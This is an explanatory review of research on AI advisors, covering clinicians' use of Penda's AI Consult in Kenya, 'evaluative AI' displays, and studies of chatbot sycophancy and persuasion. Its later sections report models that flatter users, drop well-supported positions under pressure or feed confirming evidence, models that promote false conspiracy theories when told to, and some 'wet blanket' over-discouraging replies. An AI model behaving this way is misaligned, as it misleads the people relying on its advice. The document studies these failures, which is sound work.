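Clinicians who did ask for advice often did not act on it. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records in which clinicians had used the first version of AI Consult. In 62% of these records, the clinician changed nothing in response to the advice. The researchers calculate that clinicians acted on 22% of the beneficial advice and 58% of the harmful advice.

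An audit of the most serious cases found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment the clinician had already chosen. Clinicians could follow such advice without changing their minds, whereas good advice about a risky plan had to contradict that plan. If the other harmful cases were similar, the difference between 22% and 58% may largely reflect how much easier it is to accept agreement, rather than a preference for bad advice.

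Penda then redesigned the tool to check every visit in the background. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back. Penda therefore moved the check to when the clinician finishes a field. Like the mammography safety net, the tool runs only after the clinician has written something down, but the clinician can usually change it without embarrassment. Penda reached this design through trial and error and did not measure how much the timing mattered.

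Testing revealed other faults. The software at first treated closing a red alert as finishing a field, so it checked incomplete notes and could produce another red alert. Clinicians who saw nothing on the screen waited in case a warning was coming, so Penda added the green tick. Penda also added the yellow bell for problems that did not justify a pop-up. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a baby had a cold until a yellow alert about his fast heart rate led her to listen to his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

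Penda set the threshold for red alerts as a compromise between catching errors and avoiding alert fatigue. Early versions produced too many red alerts about details missing from the patient's history. The requests were reasonable, but meeting them all would have required much fuller notes than Penda's clinicians normally wrote, so Penda relaxed the standard. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs but stopped the tool from asking for children's blood pressure, which its clinics do not routinely measure. Penda made these changes by rewriting the model's instructions and examples, without retraining it.

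### The 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits across the two groups. The tool ran silently for the clinicians without access, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

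In the main part of the study, from March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%, so a large majority of these errors remained. The ratings are imprecise, because two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately more often than chance on whether it contained an error.

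Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which at least one category came back red on its first check fell from 45% to 35%. Among the others, it stayed at 45% to 50%. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out. Some may also have learned to write notes that avoided a red result. The physicians' ratings can't fully rule this out, because they too were based on the notes.

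Penda also tracked how often a visit ended with an unresolved red alert, which it called "left in red". At the start, this happened in 35% to 40% of visits in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts made little difference. Penda then began coaching. Clinical leaders discussed real cases in which a colleague had acted on a red alert, and respected clinicians at each clinic helped others use the tool. Each clinician also learned their own left-in-red rate and how it compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

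The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could be chance, and 13% after coaching began. But Penda did not assign coaching at random, and it had also just made the tool faster and more reliable, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from coaching. Even after coaching began, the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved slipped back towards the end of the study.

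The colours were a partial guide to treatment quality. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the last treatment check was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. Because errors were still common after a green result, it could have made clinicians more confident in a wrong treatment.

Seventeen of the study's 18 authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. OpenAI also paid for the study, selected the physicians who rated the visits, and helped analyse and report the results. Penda and OpenAI both had an interest in a favourable result, although blinding the raters limited how much that interest could affect the error rates.

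### The 2026 trial

A mostly different research team then tested whether patients recovered better when clinicians used the tool (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without it between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher-level facility, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death.

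Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions because the mix of clinics differed between the groups. For instance, one clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group but only 9% in the other. The confidence interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish that the tool raised or lowered the odds of treatment failure.

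The trial was designed to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which would have been a very large effect. Bilal Mateen, one of its authors, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Any benefit may also have been harder to detect because clinicians in the comparison group had probably used the earlier version of the tool and could have retained what they learned.

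Clinicians' written work improved. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and rated diagnoses, treatment plans and the completeness of notes higher in the tool group, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for each. But the trial found no difference in whether patients with fever received antibiotics correctly, or in how clinicians managed high blood pressure and child malnutrition. Some of the improvement may therefore have been in how clinicians recorded care.

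The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Two of the trial's authors held stock options in Penda. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool, but had no role in the trial.

### One thousand red alerts

The same panel examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial:

| What the panel assessed | Result |
|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely 494, mostly 424, neutral 40, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate 31, unsafe and inappropriate 11 |
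| Did the clinician follow it? | Fully 195, partly 573, not at all 232 |
| Was the clinician's decision justified? | Yes 284, no 716 |

The panel thus approved of 918 alerts, or 92%, but clinicians followed only 19.5% in full. Clinicians rejected 232 alerts outright, and even if these included all 82 that the panel did not approve of, at least 150 were alerts it considered appropriate. Doctors have good reason to dismiss hospital drug alerts, which are often wrong, but these alerts were mostly right, and their accuracy was not enough to make clinicians act on them. A newer model would presumably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but correcting the remaining 8% would do little about the good advice that clinicians did not use.

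However, following only part of the advice was a bigger problem than rejecting it outright. Full acceptances and rejections totaled 427, so even if the panel had considered all of them unjustified, at least 289 of the 716 unjustified decisions must have been partial acceptances. The true number is probably closer to 500, since the panel is unlikely to have objected to many clinicians who followed good advice in full.

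A single count of "partly followed" responses would combine useful corrections, such as fixing a dangerous error but skipping a minor test, with token ones, such as ordering the test but leaving the error. OpenAI's anaemia case might count as partial, because the clinician added the diagnosis but the final record lists no iron studies.

The 71.6% figure also depends on what was in the records, because the panel judged decisions from those alone. If a patient had refused a test and the clinician had not written this down, a sensible decision would have looked unjustified. Advice can also be appropriate without being very useful. Njeri told Michigan Public that she finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time, but that the rest are seldom wrong.

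### Why clinicians did not act

The trial's published results do not include clinicians' reasons for their decisions, so the explanations rest on evidence from outside it. The share of visits left in red fell by about half after coaching began. Coaching can't supply a missing drug or pay for a test, so much of the inaction in early 2025 seems to have had other causes, which Penda could change. Some clinicians may not have seen the alerts, which did not always appear in the first weeks, and OpenAI says that others did not realise how important they were. Similar causes may have persisted during the trial, which provided no extra incentives to follow the advice.

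Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour. In the 2025 study, visits took a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the difference was larger in visits with many checks. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so clinicians apparently spent little extra time on the alerts. They may have followed only the quick parts of the advice, which would explain the many partial responses, but nobody has tested this. Penda also found in 2025 that some clinicians wrote their notes late, so a patient might already have collected a medicine by the time an alert flagged it.

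Clinicians might hesitate to order another test for a patient who would have to pay for it, and more than 40% of visits in the 2025 study were paid for in cash. Neither study reports whether clinicians followed alerts less often for patients paying cash than for insured ones, but Penda's records should make that comparison possible.

Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate medicine sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. They suggest that patients were more satisfied when they got the medicine they felt they needed, whether or not they needed it. A clinician who followed an alert and withdrew an unnecessary antibiotic might therefore disappoint the patient. But the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, and it did not cover how clinicians responded to alerts.

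**Missing tests and drugs.** Users of the first version told Obong'o and colleagues that it sometimes recommended tests their clinics didn't perform or medicines unavailable in Kenya. Some users of the second version also asked for advice better suited to local supplies. Such recommendations are unlikely to explain most of the inaction in the trial, because Kenyan physicians would presumably have marked down advice that clinics could never follow, though they might not have known that a clinic had run out of a drug that day.

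All 36 clinicians with the tool who answered a survey in the 2025 study said that it improved their care, but 37% of those invited did not reply. Some respondents had complaints. One said the tool kept changing its approach to a patient's treatment, and another said it objected to injections even when the notes said the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Experiences like these could make a clinician distrust later alerts that were correct. The earlier safety review by Agweyu and colleagues suggests that clinicians' overconfidence in their own plans limits the benefit of AI advice. No study has measured how much distrust or overconfidence contributed to the decisions about the 1,000 alerts.

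Penda could learn more by listing each recommendation in an alert separately and asking clinicians why they did not follow a particular one. The reasons doctors give for overriding hospital alerts have often been unreliable, but Penda could check some of its clinicians' reasons against its pharmacy stock, its laboratory's list of tests and the patient's payment method.

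## Showing evidence for and against instead of a recommendation

Clinicians in Kenya often didn't use AI Consult's advice, even when a panel of physicians agreed with it. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, argues that advisors of this kind should not give people a conclusion to accept or reject. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he proposes "evaluative AI", which shows the evidence for and against a hypothesis the user chooses, without giving a verdict.

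Miller objects to recommendations mainly because they cause fixation, in which people look for evidence about one hypothesis and neglect the others. Explaining the recommendation doesn't solve this, because the explanation usually justifies only the machine's choice. A user who disagrees learns nothing about the strengths and weaknesses of their own idea, and may give in or ignore the machine.

In Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This is a good argument for showing people evidence against their own ideas, but a weaker one for withholding a recommendation, because people could also treat the recommendation as a first conclusion to test.

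### One diagnosis presented both ways

Miller's example is a program that helps a doctor diagnose a skin lesion, which could be any of seven conditions. The table compares his design with a conventional program that uses the same findings.

| | Recommendation | Evaluative AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the doctor sees first | "Basal cell carcinoma" | Seven conditions, with the three most plausible highlighted |
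| Evidence about basal cell carcinoma | For: location, colour, scarring, occasional bleeding | For: the same four findings. Against: asymmetric shape, itchiness, recent colour change |
| If the doctor suspects melanoma | Reasons why melanoma is less likely | Evidence for and against melanoma |

A doctor who already favours basal cell carcinoma would see the evidence against it only in the evaluative version. The display resembles a column of the intelligence analyst's matrix, except that software fills it in and supporting evidence counts too. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool that shows evidence for and against a diagnosis using images of skin lesions.

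Miller intends the approach for important, infrequent decisions, where people have time to explore the options. He concedes that it takes more effort and that people who ignore recommendations might ignore evidence too. The approach also relies on the user to examine the right hypothesis. Highlighting plausible hypotheses helps, and Miller suggests that a program could step in when it strongly disagrees with the user's choice, much as the mammography safety net does.

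### Whether people decide better

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favourable test. The researchers asked 302 people to judge whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. One group saw an AI's answer and the evidence behind it. A second saw only that evidence. A third, the evaluative group, saw the evidence for and against all three price levels, also without the AI's answer. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was right about half of them.

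| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and its evidence | 82% | 74% |
| Evidence for the hidden answer | 59% | 54% |
| Evidence on all three prices | 76% | 53% |

The evaluative display greatly reduced agreement with wrong answers, but it also reduced agreement with right ones by a smaller amount. It improved people's Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap between the probabilities people give and the truth, counted as 1 or 0, so lower scores are better. The evaluative group scored 0.27, compared with 0.29 for the group that saw recommendations. The groups took about the same time.

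The advantage of showing evidence depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the rates in the table stayed the same with a better AI, recommendations would lead to more correct answers than evidence would once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. This would hold even if everyone who rejected a wrong answer then chose the right one.

In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, and paid a bonus for accuracy. The AI he used was right in 15 of 20 cases. People in the evaluative group had to click buttons to see the evidence for and against.

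| What people saw | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.173 |
| Evidence only, shown automatically | 0.185 |
| No AI | 0.200 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 |

Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and four estimates per person give a noisy measure of skill, so the experiment does not show that the evaluative design did harm, but it gives no sign of a benefit either. Of the 91 people in the evaluative group, 57 opened both sides of the evidence every time. When describing how they had decided, people in this group mentioned an average of 1.6 of the individuals' characteristics, compared with 3.1 among people without AI. Kornowicz suggests that they had left some of the thinking to the program, which Miller's design is meant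 to prevent.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports a looser test of the idea, in which 35 trauma clinicians had about two minutes per case to decide whether patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A display that highlighted abnormal findings did not significantly improve their accuracy. When the display also gave recommendations, 75% of which were correct, the odds of a right decision were 1.8 times those without AI. One doctor said that disagreement was useful even when the AI was wrong, "because it forces me to stop and think".

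However, the clinicians corrected a wrong answer after only 15 of 306 correct recommendations, so changes of mind explain only part of the improvement. The difference between the two displays was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore somewhat supports keeping recommendations, but does not show that evidence alone is worse. The display also did not let clinicians choose a hypothesis and see the case against it.

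### Telling better judgment from a lower threshold

Accuracy can stay the same while people make different kinds of mistakes. Signal detection theory separates how well people distinguish true cases from false ones and how much evidence they require before saying yes. It uses the hit rate, which is the share of true cases they accept, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of false cases they accept:

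sensitivity: d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

criterion: c = −0.5 × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Higher sensitivity means better discrimination. A criterion of 0 means the person doesn't lean toward yes or no, a positive one means they need more evidence to say yes, and a negative one means they need less.

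Suppose two doctors each examine 200 lesions, of which 100 are cancerous. Both have a sensitivity of 2, but their criteria differ:

| | c = 0 | c = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 84 | 93 |
| Cancers missed | 16 | 7 |
| False alarms | 16 | 31 |
| Correct decisions | 84% | 81% |

The doctor with the lower criterion misses fewer than half as many cancers as the other doctor but raises almost twice as many false alarms, and their accuracy differs by only three percentage points. Whether the lower criterion is better depends on how harmful a missed cancer is compared with a needless biopsy.

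*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) used these measures in an experiment with 290 people. Participants saw sets of 16 words, including misleading ones, and judged whether a particular theme was present. Some participants had no help. Others received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. An evaluative group had the tools but no recommendation.

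The groups did not differ significantly in Brier scores or sensitivity. But all three kinds of recommendation lowered the criterion by 0.19 to 0.34 compared with no AI, so people needed less evidence to say a theme was present. The evaluative group's criterion fell by 0.09, which could be chance. This group also took the longest, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who received only a recommendation.

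The lower criterion, which Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias", was not necessarily harmful. Their baseline estimate was 1.16, meaning that people were very reluctant to say yes, so recommendations moved them closer to neutral. The evidence that the evaluative design avoids the shift is thin, since its estimated effect differed from that of a bare recommendation by only 0.10, and each estimate had a standard error of 0.06. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, though all their participants were laypeople.

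The house-price results look better for evaluative AI when analyzed with the same measures. If we count agreeing with the AI as a hit when it is right and a false alarm when it is wrong, the average rates imply a sensitivity of 0.28 with recommendations and 0.61 with evidence on all three prices. People who saw the evaluative display were therefore better at telling when the AI was right. The criterion rose from −0.78 to −0.39, meaning they also agreed less readily.

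### Advice from several AIs

Another way to show people alternatives is to give them answers from several AIs. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested panels of one, three or five AIs with 260 of its 348 participants. Each participant made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether someone had a high income, would reoffend, or would want a second date. They answered, read each AI's prediction and reasons, and answered again. Every AI was right 70% of the time.

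Three AIs were better than one for predicting income, where average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and for dating, where the median rose from 64% to 68%. The number of AIs made no significant difference for reoffending. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. Agreement within the panel had a much larger effect on whether people gave up their own answer:

| Switched to the AI or the panel's majority after disagreeing with it | Income | Reoffending | Second date |
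|---|---|---|---|
| One AI | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Five AIs, unanimous | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Five AIs, split 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five AIs, split 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

A single dissenter significantly reduced conformity on the reoffending and dating tasks, but not on the income task. Advice from a panel split 4–1 still improved people's accuracy on all three tasks, but a 3–2 split did not improve it on any. People's confidence rose after unanimous advice and fell after a 3–2 split on two of the tasks. In another experiment, giving three AIs names, faces and a conversational style did not affect accuracy or conformity.

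Dissent among the AIs mainly made people less willing to switch, whether or not the majority was right. People hardly distinguished good advice from bad, with or without dissent. When three AIs unanimously contradicted someone about income, the person switched in 90% of cases where the panel was right and 79% where it was wrong. When one AI dissented, the figures were 46% and 40%.

People may also have given too much weight to the disagreement in a close split. If five AIs are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, a 3–2 majority is also right 70% of the time, because two votes on each side cancel out. The majority therefore deserves as much weight as a single AI, but people followed it less often. This may have been sensible, since the AIs had learned from the same data and probably split on the hardest cases. Shared data also makes unanimity weaker evidence, so users need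 to know how independent the advisors are.

### When balance misleads

A program that always lists evidence for and against a claim can make the question look unresolved when the evidence strongly favours one side. Journalists use the term "false balance" for giving both sides similar space in such cases.

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether showing people accurate numbers prevents this distortion. Participants saw a table showing how many critics liked a film, or how many economists agreed with a claim. Some also read one comment from each side, and knew that the researcher had chosen the comments to represent both sides. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement among the experts and distinguished less sharply between issues with strong and weak consensus, even though the table gave them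 the full count. One possible reason is dilution, in which uninformative material weakens the effect of informative material beside it.

Giving the stronger side more speakers may not help either. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 people, mostly students, mock television discussions about a vaccine for an invented disease. Discussions with five supporters of the vaccine and one opponent did not detectably protect viewers from the opponent's claims any better than discussions with three on each side. Warning viewers about false balance beforehand did reduce the influence of those claims. Such a warning would be easy to add to an evaluative AI, though no one appears to have tried it.

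### Showing how strong the evidence is

A list of evidence for and against can mislead people who count the items instead of weighing them. Suppose a doctor thinks a diagnosis has a 50% chance of being right. Three findings are each 1.5 times as likely if the diagnosis is right, and one is ten times as likely if it is wrong. The list shows three points in favour and one against, but if the findings are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ÷ 10, or about 0.34. The doctor's confidence should fall from 50% to about 25%.

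Le and colleagues displayed this kind of strength using the "weight of evidence", the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is positive when evidence supports the hypothesis and negative when it counts against it. A related seven-step scale, from "decisive against" to "decisive in favour", expresses the weights in words. A useful display would also need the starting probability, which the weights leave out, and some way to avoid counting overlapping findings twice. Kornowicz's bars, by contrast, showed how much each characteristic moved the AI's prediction, which may differ from the strength of the evidence.

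Precise weights can still mislead if the model is wrong. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and counted strongly against a high one. Every participant chose medium, but the price was high. Le and colleagues call this "deceptive evidence", and hiding the AI's answer did not protect participants from it.

A display that combines the starting probability with all the weights is also close to a recommendation, because anyone can see which hypothesis is most likely. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) accept this in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* and propose ranking the hypotheses openly. Their system would represent findings and hypotheses as a network of arguments that support or attack one another, and calculate a strength for each. In their example of a patient with a cough and fever, antivirals and antibiotics tie at 0.40 and a bronchodilator scores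 0.31. These scores depend on the weights the designer assigns and are not probabilities.

Users could challenge any weight or add their own evidence, and the system could show them which changes would bring a hypothesis to a desired strength. That would help a doctor correct a mistake in the model, but it would also show a doctor with a favourite diagnosis which evidence to discount. The proposal has no user study yet, so nobody knows which use would be more common.

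## Chatbots that agree with users and chatbots that rebut them

An evaluative display always shows evidence for and against a hypothesis. An ordinary chatbot doesn't have to, so the user sees whatever evidence the model brings up. If all of it fits the user's guess, the model can mislead them without saying anything false. A number puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960 shows how this happens.

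### The 2-4-6 task

Wason told participants that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. Many guessed something like "even numbers that go up by two" and tried 8-10-12, which also followed the rule. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so trying 1-2-3 would have exposed the mistake. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), only 6 of the 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule, though 21 eventually found it.

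Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, note that testing examples that fit a guess is efficient when the thing people are looking for is rare. It fails when the guess is narrower than the real rule, because every example that fits the guess then fits the rule too.

A chatbot that chooses the examples can create the same problem. Suppose a person thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers that go up by two" or "any even numbers", and the chatbot shows them 8-10-12. If the chatbot picked the sequence at random from all those that follow the rule, the person's confidence in the narrower rule should rise from 50% to 99%, because the sequence would always go up by two under that rule but perhaps only 1 time in 100 under the broader one. If the chatbot picked the sequence because it fitted the person's guess, they would have seen it under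 either rule, and their confidence should stay at 50%.

The person therefore needs to know how the chatbot chose the example as well as whether the example is genuine. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that someone who wrongly assumes the chatbot chose impartially will grow ever surer of their first guess, even if they follow Bayes' rule perfectly. Across many such people, the guesses get no closer to the truth. Confirmation bias would make the problem worse, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

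### What an ordinary chatbot did

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, using the rule "all three numbers must be even". Participants saw 2-4-6, stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The chatbot then showed them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. Each group's chatbot used the same model but had different instructions about which sequences to show.

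| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about the choice | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Participants with the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot deliberately confirmed their guesses, and became slightly more confident. Most people who saw random sequences also failed to find the rule, but they realised they had not found it. In a fifth group, the chatbot praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. Praise was therefore probably not why the ordinary group did badly.

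Random sequences also worked better than sequences that contradicted the guess, possibly because a contradiction can be too narrow. In the researchers' example, the chatbot answers "increases by 2" with 2-8-14, which rules out that guess but wrongly suggests that the numbers must go up in equal steps. A random sequence is more likely to disprove several wrong guesses at once. An advisor that opposes whatever the user says may therefore be less useful than one that shows a fair sample of the evidence.

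The task was short and abstract, and participants had little at stake. People who saw random sequences were also more likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating, though too few left to explain the large gap in discovery. The ordinary chatbot may have treated a stated guess as a request for an example of it, which would be more a misunderstanding than flattery but would affect the user the same way.

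### Whether agreement distorts decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a more reassuring result in a wider range of tasks. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and how the stock market would perform. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet among people who chatted, the final choices of those with opposite leanings were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than among people who didn't. Of 249 researchers who tried to predict the result, 82.3% expected the gap to widen.

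In tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. A narrower gap alone would not show that decisions improved, since people can converge on a wrong answer. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, choices converged less, but they did not move further apart than without a chat.

The two experiments are compatible. In the number task, the chatbot's sequences were almost the only evidence, and most participants had no reason to suspect how it chose them. In the decision tasks, about 38% of the arguments still opposed the user (1.63 supporting arguments for every opposing one). Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it. In line with this, choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* also found that chatbots instructed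 to reinforce people's political views did not make them more confident, while chatbots that argued against those views reduced their confidence for up to 21 days.

Sycophancy is most dangerous when the chatbot leaves out contrary evidence entirely. A chatbot that flatters the user but still mentions the main objection can do some good.

### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Developers train most chatbots partly on human judgments. In the usual method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly with that model. If people prefer an agreeable wrong answer to an unwelcome right one even 55% of the time, the agreeable answer gets the higher score. Training can then make the chatbot give agreeable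 answers consistently, even though raters preferred them only slightly.

This is probably not the only cause. Batista and Griffiths also mention that a model may treat a stated belief as a request for support, or continue a conversation in the direction the user has set. Developers have no established way to remove sycophancy during training, and *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that even carefully filtered training data can produce it.

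Too much flattery can lower users' approval, however. Participants found Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

### How sycophantic current models are

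Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models that were current in September 2026. In each of 390 scenarios, another AI played a user who pressured the model over five messages, for instance by insisting that a colleague had missed a deadline on purpose. A conversation counted as a failure if a judge model found that the chatbot had said anything unduly favourable to the user's side. Failure rates ranged from 26.2% of conversations (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). The most common fault was dropping a well-supported position when the user pressed without offering new evidence. In 94% of the failures, the faulty passage came after the first reply, so a single-question test would miss most of them.

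An instruction to put accuracy first greatly reduced sycophancy, but it also made the models colder. The researchers measured coldness in 110 separate scenarios, where a model failed if it ignored or distorted what users said about their feelings, or overrode their choices. For four models they also tried an instruction that asked for both accuracy and warmth:

| | Standard instruction | Accuracy first | Accuracy and warmth |
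|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | 5.5% | 41.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra: cold | 0.9% | 15.5% | 0.9% or less |

An advisor that resists pressure could also become stubborn when the user is right. The judge checked for this under both the standard and the accuracy instruction, and never found a model refusing to change its position in response to good evidence. So on this test, the accuracy instruction made models resist bad arguments without making them reject good ones. But the researchers wrote the combined instruction to suit their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

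The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy, so these percentages are not the rates in everyday use. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy in everyday use (quoted in Willison, 2026). Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. This resembles the trade-off in the table.

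### Rebutting people's own reasons

Conspiracy theories are a hard test for a chatbot that contradicts its users. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) summarises the older view that such theories meet believers' psychological needs, so facts should have almost no effect on their beliefs. Biased assimilation would give believers another way to dismiss the facts.

In that experiment, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4 Turbo. The model answered each person's own reasons with specific counter-evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still present two months later. A 20% fall would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, which means many participants became doubtful without abandoning the theory. Pennycook told MIT Sloan that "evidence matters much more than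 we thought it did", provided it relates to what people actually believe.

In *Just the facts*, a later study, researchers varied the conversations across eight groups totaling 1,297 people to find out what caused the effect. It persisted when the AI was brief, when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade, and when participants knew that it aimed to change their minds. It disappeared only when the AI had to persuade people without presenting any counter-evidence. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested 955 people and found that the dialogues also worked when people thought they were talking to a human, so the effect does not depend on special trust in machines.

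Fitting the evidence to the person may also matter, because a fact sheet may not address a reader's reason for believing a claim. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports an experiment with 789 people in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Those who discussed their suspicions with a chatbot ended up believing them 0.38 standard deviations less than people who had discussed something else or read a fact sheet.

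These findings support presenting contrary evidence directly, as long as it addresses the user's reasons. The AI can also be brief and open about its purpose without losing the effect. But the experiments measured how far people moved away from theories the researchers expected to be false, so a chatbot that weakened every belief it discussed would have done equally well.

### The same skill used to promote falsehood

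In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite case. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

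| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The AI was roughly as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them, except where it had to be accurate. In the first experiment, participants also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them, and their trust in AI rose more after the AI misled them. A company that trained its chatbot on such ratings would reward the version that misled people.

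Large changes of mind, however, were more often toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. People were also much more willing to share what they had learned when the AI had debunked a theory than when it had promoted one.

The accuracy instruction cut the promotion of conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and left debunking almost unaffected, partly because GPT-4o then often argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. Even without the accuracy instruction, GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points on average.

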